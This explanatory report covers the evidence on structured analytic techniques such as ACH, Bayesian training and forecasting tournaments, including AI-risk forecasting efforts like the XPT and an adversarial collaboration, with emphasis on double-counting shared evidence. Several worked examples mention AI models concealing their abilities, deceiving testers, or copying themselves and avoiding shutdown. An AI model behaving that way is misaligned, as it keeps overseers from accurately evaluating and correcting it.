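The analysts had to judge which of four invented tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population and 12 facts about the man, such as his languages and whether he had a job. They also knew how common each trait was in each tribe. In the story, a truth serum guaranteed that his answers were accurate.

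| Tribe | Share of population | Correct probability | Probability if the analyst ignores population shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acanda | 5% | 8% | about 35% |
| Bango | 20% | 15% | about 16% |
| Conda | 30% | 46% | about 34% |
| Dengo | 45% | 31% | about 15% |

The researchers measured error as the average gap between an analyst's four probabilities and the correct ones.

| Result | With ACH | Without ACH |
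|---|---|---|
| Average error | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| Total of the four probabilities | 177% | 154% |
| Correlation between the analyst's ranking of the tribes and the correct one | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| Correlation between how useful the analyst rated each fact and how useful it was | 0.68 | 0.17 |

Only the difference in the last row was statistically significant. The confidence interval for the difference in error ran from 0.02 in favour of ACH to 0.11 against it. The trial therefore makes a large benefit from ACH unlikely on this kind of problem, though it doesn't prove that ACH does harm.

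Both groups did badly. Someone who ignored all the evidence and gave each tribe 25% would have had an error of only 0.135. The main problem was that the analysts' probabilities added up to far more than 100%, although the man had to belong to exactly one tribe.

ACH users were much better at recognising which facts were useful, but this did not improve their probabilities. Among analysts who worked in their own way, those who rated the facts more accurately also made smaller errors (a correlation of −0.42), but among ACH users the correlation was only −0.10. The researchers suspected that the scoring caused this, because ACH has analysts judge each item carefully and then reduces those judgements to a sum of minuses.

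### What the analysts wrote down

Dhami, Belton and Mandel examined the written work of the same 50 analysts. Their paper explains the trial's results but doesn't count as a second trial.

| What analysts did | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Identified all 12 relevant facts | 23 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
| Considered how diagnostic the evidence was | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Checked how sensitive the conclusion was to key items | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
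| Used the tribes' shares of the population | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Chose the correct tribe as most likely | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |

ACH made the analysts more thorough in several ways, but most of them left out the population shares, which have no place in the table. Because the Acanda are rare, an analyst who ignores the shares will think the man is about four times as likely to be one as he really is. AI forecasters can make the same mistake if they fill in a table about whether a lab's new model has some ability without considering how often such models have turned out to have it.

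Only five of the 25 analysts relied solely on inconsistent evidence, as ACH requires, while 19 used both consistent and inconsistent evidence. Dhami and colleagues judged that only one analyst applied the scoring rule consistently. A defender of ACH could reply that the analysts didn't follow it properly, but they had just finished their training and had the steps in front of them, so agencies can hardly expect stricter use from busy analysts.

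In the comparison group, 16 people drew a table without being told to, and 20 used some kind of scoring rule. The trial therefore mostly compared ACH with methods that resembled it and that participants had devised themselves, which may be one reason the results were so similar.

### Correcting the probabilities afterwards

The largest improvement in the trial came from coherentisation, which the researchers applied after the analysts had finished. They adjusted each analyst's four probabilities to add up to 100% while changing them as little as possible.

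Suppose an AI forecaster sees a 40% chance that the main explanation of recent AI progress is broad ability, a 60% chance that it is checkable tasks and a 30% chance that it is inflated scores. These add up to 130%, so the method subtracts 10 percentage points from each, leaving 30%, 50% and 20%. A simpler method is to divide each figure by 1.3, which gives about 31%, 46% and 23%.

Coherentisation cut the analysts' average error from 0.23 to 0.15, and the simpler method would have cut it to 0.13. Correcting the probabilities and then averaging all 50 analysts cut the error by 61%, to 0.09. Averaging only two or three analysts achieved most of the gain from averaging.

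Some of that gain required no insight from the analysts, since the researchers found that averaging reduced the error of random answers by a similar amount. If random answers each add up to 100%, their average will be close to 25% for every tribe, and the error close to 0.135. The analysts' average did better than this, and it ranked the tribes more accurately as the group grew, whereas the ranking from random answers did not improve. So the analysts did know something about the answer, although this was hard to see in their individual probabilities.

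Neither correction fixes double-counting. Someone who counts one mathematical proof three times can still give probabilities that add up to 100%, and averaging does not help if everyone in the group made the same mistake.

### Other trials of ACH

The tribe problem gave analysts exact figures, which real intelligence work seldom does. Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, tried to make the evidence more realistic. They asked 227 Canadian graduates to decide whether graffiti suspects were gang members or street artists. In each of six cases, participants saw a background check that called one answer "likely" or "highly likely", and claims from two informants with NATO reliability grades. Participants had first stated the probability they attached to each phrase and grade, so the researchers could work out what their own reading of the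 evidence implied.

ACH users' estimates were no closer to those implied probabilities than other participants' estimates. ACH users were also slightly less consistent. In pairs of cases with equally strong evidence but the two answers swapped, their probabilities differed by 22 percentage points on average, compared with 18 for the others. This difference fell just short of statistical significance.

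ACH users also gave weight to worthless evidence. An informant with a 50% chance of being right adds nothing, but participants' ratings gave such an informant's claim about 32% of the weight of a claim that was certain to be true. At that rate, three worthless informants would almost cancel out one who was completely reliable. Karvetski and Mandel couldn't tell whether the other group made the same error, because only ACH users rated each item. This is a reason for a forecaster filling in a table about AI to leave out rumours about unreleased models, since a rumour in the table is likely to affect the result even when the forecaster thinks it worthless.

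Both groups underreacted to the evidence as a whole. The probabilities implied by their own readings of the evidence averaged 33 percentage points from an even chance, but the probabilities they gave, once adjusted to add up to 100%, averaged only 13 points away. In real forecasting, this underreaction could partly hide the effect of double-counting. A forecaster who removes duplicate evidence but still underreacts to the rest may end up too close to their starting estimate.

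Trials with other kinds of participants and problems have also been discouraging. According to Karvetski and Mandel, Whitesmith (2019) found that ACH reduced neither confirmation bias nor the effect of the order in which people saw the evidence. Maegherman and colleagues (2020) gave 191 law students a criminal case and let them choose further questions to investigate. One group learned ACH and the other read about cognitive bias. Both groups mostly chose questions that might clear the suspect, and they gave similar estimates of guilt. Only about a third of the ACH group said they had used the ACH table.

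According to Product on Purpose's online guide *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH)*, Otzipka (2025) found that ACH made participants more confident in their judgements of guilt but neither more accurate nor less biased. If this holds up, it is worse than no effect, because a policymaker may act on a forecaster's confidence.

The standard layout of the ACH table may itself be a disadvantage. In a 2024 experiment, 161 staff and students at a British university compared two hypotheses using 12 items of evidence. One group saw the standard table, with hypotheses across the top, another saw it turned on its side, and a third read the information as text. The puzzle was designed so that people who considered only supporting evidence would choose the wrong hypothesis. Most people with the sideways table chose correctly, while most in the other two groups did not. Turning the table is easy, but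 one experiment with two hypotheses is weak evidence for doing so.

The same research included 62 Dutch analysts and officer cadets. About two-thirds of them weighed evidence for and against each hypothesis, and nearly all of those considered how credible the evidence was. Only a third of the nine people who relied on inconsistent evidence alone considered credibility. That group is small, but the result does not support Heuer's advice to concentrate on inconsistent evidence.

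A 2024 review of six experiments concluded that ACH has little or no overall benefit and may do harm, although parts of it might be useful. The review advised agencies not to require ACH.

### Trials with overlapping evidence

The trial with 50 analysts cannot show whether ACH helps with correlated evidence. To calculate the correct probabilities, the researchers assumed that the facts about the man were conditionally independent. The analysts knew how common each trait was in each tribe, but not how often two traits occurred together. The traits included having a job and high socio-economic status, which tend to go together. An analyst who discounted one of them for this reason could have been further from the "correct" answer.

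A small discount for redundancy could have changed which tribe was most likely. Together, the 12 facts favour Conda over Dengo by only about 2.2 to 1, and the ratio must be above 1.5 to make up for Dengo's larger population. If one fact with a ratio of about 1.5 in favour of Conda were redundant, the two tribes would be about equally likely.

Dhami and colleagues saw no sign in the written work that analysts had considered links between the facts, so the scoring probably treated the two groups fairly. But the finding is worrying, because half of these analysts had just learned a technique for weighing evidence, and it apparently didn't prompt them to ask whether any of the evidence overlapped.

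In the graffiti experiment, Karvetski and Mandel told participants to assume that all the evidence was independent. *Improving Probability Judgment in Intelligence Analysis* (Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin, 2020) used correlated evidence to compare ACH with a method based on Bayes' theorem. Neither method improved accuracy or handled the correlation well, and people's average judgement was less accurate after they used ACH than before.

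Karvetski and Mandel report that ACH users tended to rate two perfectly correlated facts as if they were independent, even though the second added nothing to the first. Making the overlap more obvious made this error more common. They suggest that people were following a simple rule, "copy repeating patterns". Someone who notices that two rows match can save effort by entering the same ratings twice.

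Enke and Zimmermann found the opposite when they gave people a hint about overlapping reports. Their participants had to give a single estimate, so noticing the overlap gave them a reason to change it. In an ACH table, identical ratings for duplicate rows look correct, so a warning beside the table may help less than merging the rows first.

Other research suggests that people can notice dependence between sources without adjusting for it. In an experiment with a medical case and a criminal case, participants correctly identified which sources depended on one another when asked, but on average they gave dependent evidence as much weight as independent evidence when they revised their beliefs. Those who thought the dependence was strong discounted the evidence more. In an online experiment with simple visual judgements, however, participants adjusted well to correlated signals after very little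 training. They made many similar judgements in a row, which is a kind of practice AI forecasters rarely get.

None of these trials tested source checks. The man in the tribe problem could not lie, the informants in the graffiti cases came with reliability grades, and nobody had to discover that two reports came from the same person. A proper test would give people several reports with a hidden common origin and enough clues to find it, then measure whether those who performed a source check double-counted less.

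### The case for using ACH anyway

Heuer valued ACH for its audit trail as well as its accuracy. The audit trail records what analysts considered and how they reached their conclusion. The trials mostly scored people's judgements, so they did little to test this benefit, which could be considerable for AI evidence. If a table names the source of each row, a reader can see that three rows come from Anthropic, which is much harder to spot in an essay. But this helps only if someone reads the table critically, and the forecaster would get the same benefit from a plain list of evidence without scores.

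Analysts can also use the table to find exactly where they disagree. Dhami and colleagues describe an experiment by Convertino and others in which nine groups of three students used a collaborative version of ACH. Because every group used ACH, the experiment doesn't show whether the method itself helped. Confirmation bias was stronger in groups whose members started with similar beliefs. A team of AI forecasters who all expect rapid progress therefore can't count on the table to correct them, and would do better to bring in someone who disagrees.

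In a 2017 review, Coulthart reached a favourable conclusion about ACH and considered the evidence for it highly credible. Most of the larger trials had not yet been published. The early trials had few participants, and some lacked a suitable comparison group.

The later trials also have weaknesses, since they were short exercises with invented cases and most participants were students, members of the public or early-career analysts. A technique designed for difficult problems with many documents might do better in real work. But the tribe problem should have suited ACH well, because analysts had all the hypotheses and reliable evidence. It is hard to see why scoring rules that failed there would work better when the evidence is vague.

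There is little evidence from real intelligence work on whether these techniques make assessments better or worse. In a study for the research organisation RAND, Artner, Girven and Bruce found that the techniques' effects were not routinely measured.

David Mandel worked on the trial with 50 analysts, both of the 2020 experiments and the critical review, so if his way of testing ACH puts the technique at a disadvantage, much of the evidence against it is affected. But Whitesmith and Maegherman's team worked separately and also found no benefit, so the case against ACH does not depend on one group of researchers.

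Mandel and Tetlock (2018), in *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*, argue that the many intelligence officials who defend structured techniques as better than nothing are probably wrong. They add that agencies are certainly wrong to assume that analysts without such a technique must be relying on flawed intuition. They want outside scientists to propose methods, test them in rigorous experiments or tournaments, and then run trials inside the agencies, because a method that works in a tournament may fail in practice.

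IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research body, paid four large academic teams through its CREATE programme to develop software that helps groups reason together. One team produced BARD, a program for building Bayesian networks, and *Individuals vs. BARD* describes an experiment by that team.

Testing ACH on language models would be much cheaper than testing it on people. A trial could give one model the same questions with and without the technique, and include duplicate evidence in some of them. The results would apply to models rather than people, but forecasters who ask a model to fill in their ACH tables need to know them.

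### Training in Bayesian reasoning

The evidence is better for a short lesson in probability. Mandel (2015), in *Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts*, gave 43 analysts similar sets of problems before and immediately after the lesson. Afterwards, their probabilities added up more accurately and were closer to what Bayes' theorem requires. The share of analysts who chose, in all eight problems, the answer they had called more probable rose from 53% to 83%.

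The training used natural sampling trees, which replace percentages with numbers of cases. Suppose 20 out of 100 AI models conceal abilities, and a test flags 16 of those 20 and 16 of the other 80. The counts make it easy to see that a flagged model has an even chance of concealing abilities, since 16 of the 32 flagged models do.

The same tree also makes copied reports easy to spot. A second, independent test would flag about 13 of the 16 models that conceal abilities and only about 3 of the other 16. A news story that repeats the first result applies equally to all 32, so it doesn't help separate the two groups.

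Mandel tested the analysts straight after the lesson, so the improvement may have faded later. The experiment measured whether their judgements were coherent, not whether they stopped counting overlapping evidence twice. The Bayesian method that Karvetski and colleagues tested failed, which is a reason for caution here. A tree can show that a copied report adds nothing, but only if the person drawing it already knows the report is a copy.

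## Do superforecasters and tournaments apply these methods to AI questions?

Forecasting tournaments use some of the intelligence agencies' methods, but largely neglect the possibility that different sources share an origin. Organisers have trained forecasters to use base rates, question their assumptions and consider opposing views. However, none of the ten principles in the best-known training course covers checking whether two sources depend on each other, and the usual way of scoring long-range AI questions gives forecasters little reason to check on their own.

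### From Iraq to superforecasters

Tournaments and the newer sourcing rules are both partly responses to the Iraq failure. As part of their response, the agencies created IARPA, their research body, which ran its first series of forecasting tournaments from 2010 to 2015. Five university-based teams competed to give the most accurate daily probabilities on questions such as whether Russia would test an intercontinental missile by a certain date.

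The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won the tournament. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (Mellers et al., 2015) covers two years in which 743 participants made more than 150,000 forecasts about 199 events. Forecasting skill was surprisingly consistent over time, so the project could group its best performers into teams of superforecasters. *Forecasting tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers et al., 2014) also credits the win to training, incentives for rigorous thinking in teams and prediction markets, and better formulas for combining forecasts.

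### What the training taught

In the first year, the project randomly assigned forecasters to a course in probability, a course in scenarios or no course. The training took no more than an hour. The probability course covered base rates, how to update on new evidence and the value of averaging independent evidence. The scenario course closely resembled the training intelligence analysts already received. It taught forecasters to make their probabilities add up, challenge their assumptions and imagine the best and worst cases.

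The project measured accuracy with the Brier score, where lower is better. For a yes-or-no question, the score is twice the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecast of 70% scores 0.18 if the event happens, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.5.

| Year | Average score, no training | Average score, training | Improvement |
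|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.38 (either course) | 10% (probability), 11% (scenarios) |
| 2 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 12% |
| 3 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 6% |
| 4 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 7% |

These gains are modest, but they come from randomised trials with real questions, which is better evidence than most structured analytic techniques have.

The two courses worked about equally well in the first year, and the project then merged them. From the third year, forecasters learned ten principles with the acronym CHAMPS KNOW. These include using comparison classes (groups of similar past cases), updating forecasts when appropriate and learning about powerful people's preferences, but none of the ten mentions assumptions.

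The principle closest to a source check is "Hunt for the right information". In the fourth year, trained forecasters ticked boxes to show which principles they had used in each explanation, and they ticked this one in nearly two-thirds of the explanations with at least one box ticked, but those forecasts were not significantly more accurate than the others. Only the use of comparison classes was significantly linked to better forecasts.

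The training therefore covered why independent evidence is valuable, but its ten principles did not include checking for independence. A forecaster could follow all ten and still count five articles about one press release as five independent sources.

### What forecasters' written reasons show

A ticked box is weak evidence of how a forecaster reasoned. In *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues (2022) used software to analyse 69,263 explanations that forecasters wrote in the Good Judgment Project and 27,507 from a 2019 IARPA tournament.

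The software looked for comparison classes and measured dialectical complexity, which is high when a writer struggles with conflicting views, and elaborative complexity, which is high when a writer gives many reasons for one view. In the Good Judgment Project, accuracy correlated at 0.32 with the use of comparison classes and 0.28 with dialectical complexity. In 2019, those correlations were 0.18 and 0.20. Elaborative complexity correlated with accuracy at 0.11 in 2019, no better than the explanation's word count, at 0.12.

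Better forecasters apparently engage more with opposing views, even without an ACH table. But the correlations are fairly small, and the largest accounts for only about 10% of the variation in accuracy.

In the study, forecasters' own reports of using comparison classes had a correlation of only 0.29 with the software's assessment of what they had written, so self-reports need checking.

Karvetski and colleagues measured the use of sources by counting web links and quotations. Better forecasters in the Good Judgment Project included more of both, although quotations made no significant difference in 2019. Five articles about one press release add as much to a link count as five unrelated investigations, so the study doesn't show whether top forecasters check for shared origins. Researchers could find out by tracing the links to their original sources and testing whether forecasters who relied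 on fewer duplicates were more accurate.

Teamwork improved accuracy about twice as much as training did, even though it makes forecasts less independent. In the project's fourth year, for example, one forecaster gave a 15% chance of a no-fly zone over Syria and explained why. Another read the explanation and lowered her own forecast from 30% to 15%, citing it as her reason. The change may well have improved her forecast, but both forecasts now rested partly on the same argument.

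The platform recorded this link, so the organisers could see who had influenced whom. They can also allow for dependence when they combine forecasts. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Phil Tetlock on predicting catastrophes, why keep your politics secret*, Tetlock recommends making a pooled forecast more extreme "in proportion to the diversity of the viewpoints" behind it. That adjustment accounts for overlap between forecasters, but it doesn't correct for overlap in one person's evidence, such as the same finding read in five places.

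### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The largest tournament on AI risk so far is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 80 superforecasters and 89 experts also considered nuclear weapons, pandemics and climate change. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the first stages. Participants made their own forecasts, then worked in online groups made up of either superforecasters or experts. Later in the four-stage process, the organisers brought the two together.

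Starting alone was a useful safeguard because it recorded each participant's view before the others could influence it, but the reading material weakened this safeguard. For the AI questions, it listed seven earlier estimates and surveys, four of which gave 5%. A reader could easily take this as agreement among independent sources, although the people behind the estimates may have read one another's work. Participants who moved towards 5% because of this list were relying on the same material as everyone else.

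The XPT's organisers asked for detailed explanations and gave prizes for good ones, especially those that helped other people forecast accurately. This gave participants a reason to point out duplicated evidence, but the number of questions left them little time to look for it. *The rationale shaped hole at the heart of forecasting* notes that nearly all tournaments have 30 or more questions because organisers need that many to identify the best forecasters. The XPT had 59, so spending one hour checking sources for each would have taken more than a working week.

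| Median forecast for 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction | 0.38% | 3% |
| AI causes a catastrophe | 2.13% | 12% |

Forecasters also disagreed within their own groups. A quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction at 0.25% or less, and another quarter put it at 12% or more.

Months of discussion changed few minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, say this would be puzzling if participants had been weighing evidence as Bayes' theorem requires, but less so if they were looking for confirmation of their views and ran little risk that the outcome would soon embarrass them. As evidence, they found that the participants most worried about AI made particularly extreme forecasts for the long term but not the short term. These participants also overestimated how worried others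 were.

Some of the stubbornness may be reasonable. Forecasters who have already heard an argument and allowed for it have no reason to change their forecasts when they hear it again, so a debate that mostly repeats familiar arguments shouldn't move people who follow Bayes' theorem, even if their initial forecasts were far apart.

### How the XPT forecasts have done so far

The institute has since scored the XPT questions whose outcomes are known, which are 38 of 172 when it counts the parts of questions separately. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups underestimated AI. Four of the outcomes concerned AI systems' scores on three benchmarks and their gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. This table shows the probability that each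 group gave to what actually happened:

| AI outcome | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold medal | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

Each ratio is a likelihood ratio favouring the experts' view of AI progress over the superforecasters' view. Multiplying them gives about 65, which probably overstates the case for trusting the experts on AI, because all four outcomes depended heavily on how fast large language models improved. If the first surprise made the other three almost certain, the combined ratio would be between 2 and 4. The true value is probably between these extremes, because the tests measure partly different skills.

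The experts also had no advantage on other subjects. Both groups expected clean hydrogen to become much cheaper than it did, and the experts' median forecast was further from the truth. A general tendency to expect fast technical progress would explain both results, without any special insight into AI. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on these questions and their views on long-term risks. The results therefore give no good reason to favor either 3% or 0.38%.

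### The expert panel and Metaculus

The XPT forecasts predate ChatGPT. The Forecasting Research Institute now also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys experts about AI progress and publishes monthly reports with an analysis of every question. Repeated surveys can show when opinions change. But if many members change their forecasts after one company's announcement, their agreement reflects one piece of evidence. The panel could usefully ask each member which source most influenced their answer, as the Good Judgment Project did when forecasters updated.

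Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts, requires competition entrants to submit their own work and normally forbids them to share accounts or enter more than once. These rules stop one person from posing as several, but they don't ensure that forecasts are independent. Entrants may consult AI tools as long as the final forecasts reflect their own decisions, so a hundred people could follow the rules and still rely on the same chatbot's summary of the evidence.

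### Two months with the other side

In devil's advocacy, one analyst makes the best possible case against a view that most colleagues share, whether or not the analyst believes it. After the XPT, the Forecasting Research Institute tried a related method, adversarial collaboration, in which people who really disagree work together to find out why.

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the project, which ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023. The researchers recruited 11 people who were sceptical that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, mostly superforecasters, and 11 who were concerned that it would. The definition of existential catastrophe covered human extinction and a collapse lasting at least a million years. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Every two weeks,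 each participant had a video call with someone from the other side. They summarised each other's views and looked for questions whose answers might change their minds.

| Median probability of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned participants | 25% | 20% |

The debate explained little of even this small movement. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them cited the growing response to AI risk from governments and the public. GPT-4 had just come out, and AI regulation was in the news. Those three changes had a common cause, so they are not three independent pieces of evidence that the discussions worked.

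Rosenberg and colleagues considered four reasons for the lasting disagreement. The first was that the two sides had not understood each other. The researchers found moderate evidence against this, since participants could summarise the opposing arguments well. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, a 2025 survey of AI experts, found that those least familiar with AI safety were the least concerned. But unfamiliarity can't be the main reason for the scepticism in Rosenberg's project, where the sceptics read a series of essays on AI risk and spent weeks discussing it. People who find the arguments weak may also choose not to study them, which would produce the survey's result even if study changed nobody's mind.

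Different expectations for the next few years explained little of the disagreement either. One of the best questions they found was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They estimated that the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents by only about 5%, from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points.

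Long-term expectations mattered more. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform people in most economically relevant mental work by 2100, with medians of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned group. But the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, including huge population losses and widespread misery.

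The fourth reason was a difference in worldview. The sceptics tended to assume the world changes slowly and to distrust long chains of theoretical argument. The concerned group started from the observation that more intelligent species, such as humans, have often wiped out less intelligent ones when they arrived.

A key assumptions check is designed to expose beliefs like these. The collaboration exposed them but could not show which were right. Forecasts that rest on the same beliefs are also not independent. If the world is about to change much faster than the sceptics assume, all 11 could be wrong for the same reason.

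Peer influence was another source of dependence. For both groups, one of the most informative questions was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk. Following well-informed colleagues is sensible if they have learned something new, but if ten people follow a colleague who has seen a new finding, all 11 changes of mind reflect that one finding.

### Which techniques have a counterpart?

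The table compares four techniques with the Good Judgment Project's training and format, the XPT, and the adversarial collaboration. The last column shows why instructions alone don't establish what forecasters do.

| Technique | Status in tournament practice | What organisers ask for | What individuals do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis table | Partial counterpart | "a probability distribution over the answer bins", with no table of evidence | More accurate forecasters engage more with conflicting views |
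| Source check | No trace in the ten training principles | "Hunt for the right information", without a check on where it came from | Superforecasters include more links, but nobody has measured how many share an origin |
| Key assumptions check | Partial counterpart | "Explore assumptions", in first-year scenario training but not in the later ten principles | Participants in the collaboration identified assumptions that divided them |
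| Devil's advocacy | Required in the adversarial collaboration, partial counterpart elsewhere | "summarize one another's views" in the collaboration, "Other perspectives should inform forecasts" in training | Participants summarised opposing views well but hardly moved |

The first row understates one advantage of tournaments. Forecasters must divide 100% among a set of answers, exactly one of which will turn out to be right. This requirement builds in the correction that greatly improved the 50 British analysts' probabilities in the ACH trial.

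### Are the probabilities too unreliable for policy?

Two Princeton researchers, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, think governments should disregard numerical estimates of existential risk from AI. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that forecasters can justify a probability only with similar past cases, a reliable theory, or judgement. In their view, extinction caused by AI has no similar past cases and no reliable theory like the one astronomers use for asteroid impacts. That leaves judgement, which the public needs some reason to trust.

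Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good record on other questions, the obvious reason to trust a forecaster on AI risk, can't show skill at judging very rare events. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. If the two answer different questions, each would need to make around 100 million forecasts for the better one to have a 95% chance of coming out ahead on one common scoring rule, and around a trillion with the Brier score.

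This overstates the difficulty, because organisers can give both forecasters the same questions. Their scores then differ only on events with a true probability below 1%, and most of the luck cancels out. With the other assumptions unchanged, about 100,000 questions would be enough with either rule. If every question were about such rare events, about 1,000 would be enough. That is still about twice the 481 questions covered by the explanations from four years of the Good Judgment Project. The rare events would also have to be independent, and skill at predicting them might not carry over to AI.

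Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that averaging many people's forecasts solves the problem, because the forecasters may share the same biases. For example, people who already worry about AI may be more likely to take up forecasting or AI safety research.

Forecasters can reply that a policymaker who ignores probabilities still guesses, only less visibly. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restrictions on AI development are likely to increase existential risk, which is also a judgement about an unprecedented event. They put the burden of proof on those who want to restrict people's freedom. That principle is reasonable for a democracy, but it doesn't make their own prediction more reliable.

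Some evidence suggests that people can forecast further ahead than a typical tournament requires. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) analysed forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 for up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons. However, the study covered subjects that change slowly, and AI has been changing fast.

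Some decisions don't depend on a precise probability. One participant in the adversarial collaboration compared a 1% chance that 60% of humanity dies with a 25% chance and said "both forecasts easily cross the threshold of being 'too damn high'". A government that agreed could fund safety research without settling the dispute. Halting AI development would have enormous costs, so that decision is more likely to depend on which figure is right.

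Narayanan and Kapoor are more favourable to forecasts of AI milestones, such as benchmark results and economic effects, because people can check them. The XPT supports their point that such forecasts can be checked, but it does not support confidence in the forecasts, since superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the four AI outcomes that occurred.

The objection is a convincing argument against treating a median of 0.38% or 3% as a measured risk, but a weaker one against publishing the forecasts with their reasons. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves ask for a clear account of the process and evidence behind each forecast, and they praise the XPT for providing one. Readers need this account to find out whether several forecasters relied on the same source.

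### Does the scoring reward independence checks?

When a question resolves soon, ordinary scoring rewards a forecaster for noticing copied evidence. In the earlier example, three reports say that an AI model conceals its abilities. If all three are copies of one report, the correct probability is 50%, but a forecaster who treats them as independent will say 94%. Over many such questions, a forecaster who checks for copying will have an average Brier score of 0.50, compared with 0.89 for one who doesn't (lower is better).

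Forecasters would have to wait more than seventy years to collect that reward on a question about 2100, and they could not collect it after human extinction. Before the XPT began, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) acknowledged in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary tournaments were poorly suited to such questions, partly because feedback on accuracy arrives slowly.

The XPT used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting one another's forecasts. The idea is that if everyone tries hard to find the truth, the best guess about other people's answers is also the truth. In tests on subjects such as the effects of Covid-19 policies, reciprocal scoring produced forecasts as good as those from ordinary scoring.

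Scoring forecasters on how closely they match the group's median can fail when the whole group makes the same mistake. If most forecasters overlook copying among their sources and the median is 94%, a forecaster who discovers the copying and answers 50% will miss the median by 44 percentage points. Answering 94% would earn a better score, even though the forecaster knows it is wrong. Checking for copying improves the score only if the forecaster expects others to check too, or can persuade them. The XPT's prizes for good explanations helped by giving forecasters a reason to share such a discovery.

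Published forecasts make the problem worse. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that future participants may use the XPT's medians as a starting point, since everyone knows that everyone else has seen them. A second tournament could then produce similar figures without adding much independent support for the first.

Organisers could instead grade people on their methods, as the Good Judgment Project did when it judged some forecasters on how well they followed the training guidelines. Other participants found this group's explanations more useful, but the group's forecasts were less accurate than those of people judged on accuracy alone. Adding "check your sources" to a list of graded principles might therefore produce longer explanations without better forecasts.

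A more promising approach would be to ask forecasters to judge whether pieces of evidence are independent. Organisers could ask for the probability that two reports of an AI system's abilities rely on the same test results, then trace both reports to their origins. The answer could be available within days, and the scores would show which forecasters are good at recognising shared evidence.

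## How do forecasters handle one AI event that bears on several questions?

A conditional forecast is an estimate of how likely one event is if another happens. Forecasters can use conditional forecasts to record in advance how news on one question should change their answers to others. For example, a forecaster might estimate the risk of a serious accident if a new model deceives its testers. If a company later discloses such a deception, the forecaster will know how much to change their accident forecast.

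Several related events are harder to handle than one, because their effects overlap. The Forecasting Research Institute has tried to measure this overlap by asking superforecasters about every combination of four warning signs of human extinction.

### The coherence rule

Let U be the outcome a forecaster cares about most and c another event that bears on it. P(U|c) is the probability of U if c happens. The chance of both happening is P(U|c) × P(c), and U can't be less likely than U and c together:

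P(U) ≥ P(U|c) × P(c)

Suppose a forecaster gives a 2% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, a 40% chance of a major AI accident by 2030, and a 10% chance of extinction if the accident happens. The accident scenario alone implies a 40% × 10% = 4% chance of extinction, twice the forecaster's overall estimate, so at least one of the three estimates is wrong.

The rule also limits how much an event can raise a forecast. Someone who puts the probability of extinction at 2% and of the accident at 40% can't raise their extinction estimate above 5% when the accident happens. A forecaster who would assign a high probability to extinction after a likely event should therefore already assign it a fairly high one.

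Not everyone treats a mismatch between a forecaster's initial probability and the one implied by their conditional forecasts as a mistake to correct. *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world*, co-written by Rajashree Agrawal, describes a forecaster who gives an outcome a 10% probability, then considers a related event and makes conditional forecasts that imply 13%. The essay counts this change as a sign that the event is informative. But if the forecaster now says 13% whether or not the event happens, the event carries no information about the outcome. The forecaster has learned something from thinking about the event, and should correct the 10%.

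### Finding questions that would change forecasters' minds

*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes the institute's attempt to find the events that matter most to forecasts of AI risk. A conditional tree is a simple Bayesian network whose branches show how the probability of a final outcome changes depending on whether earlier events happen. The final outcome in this study was AI causing the human population to fall below 5,000 by 2100.

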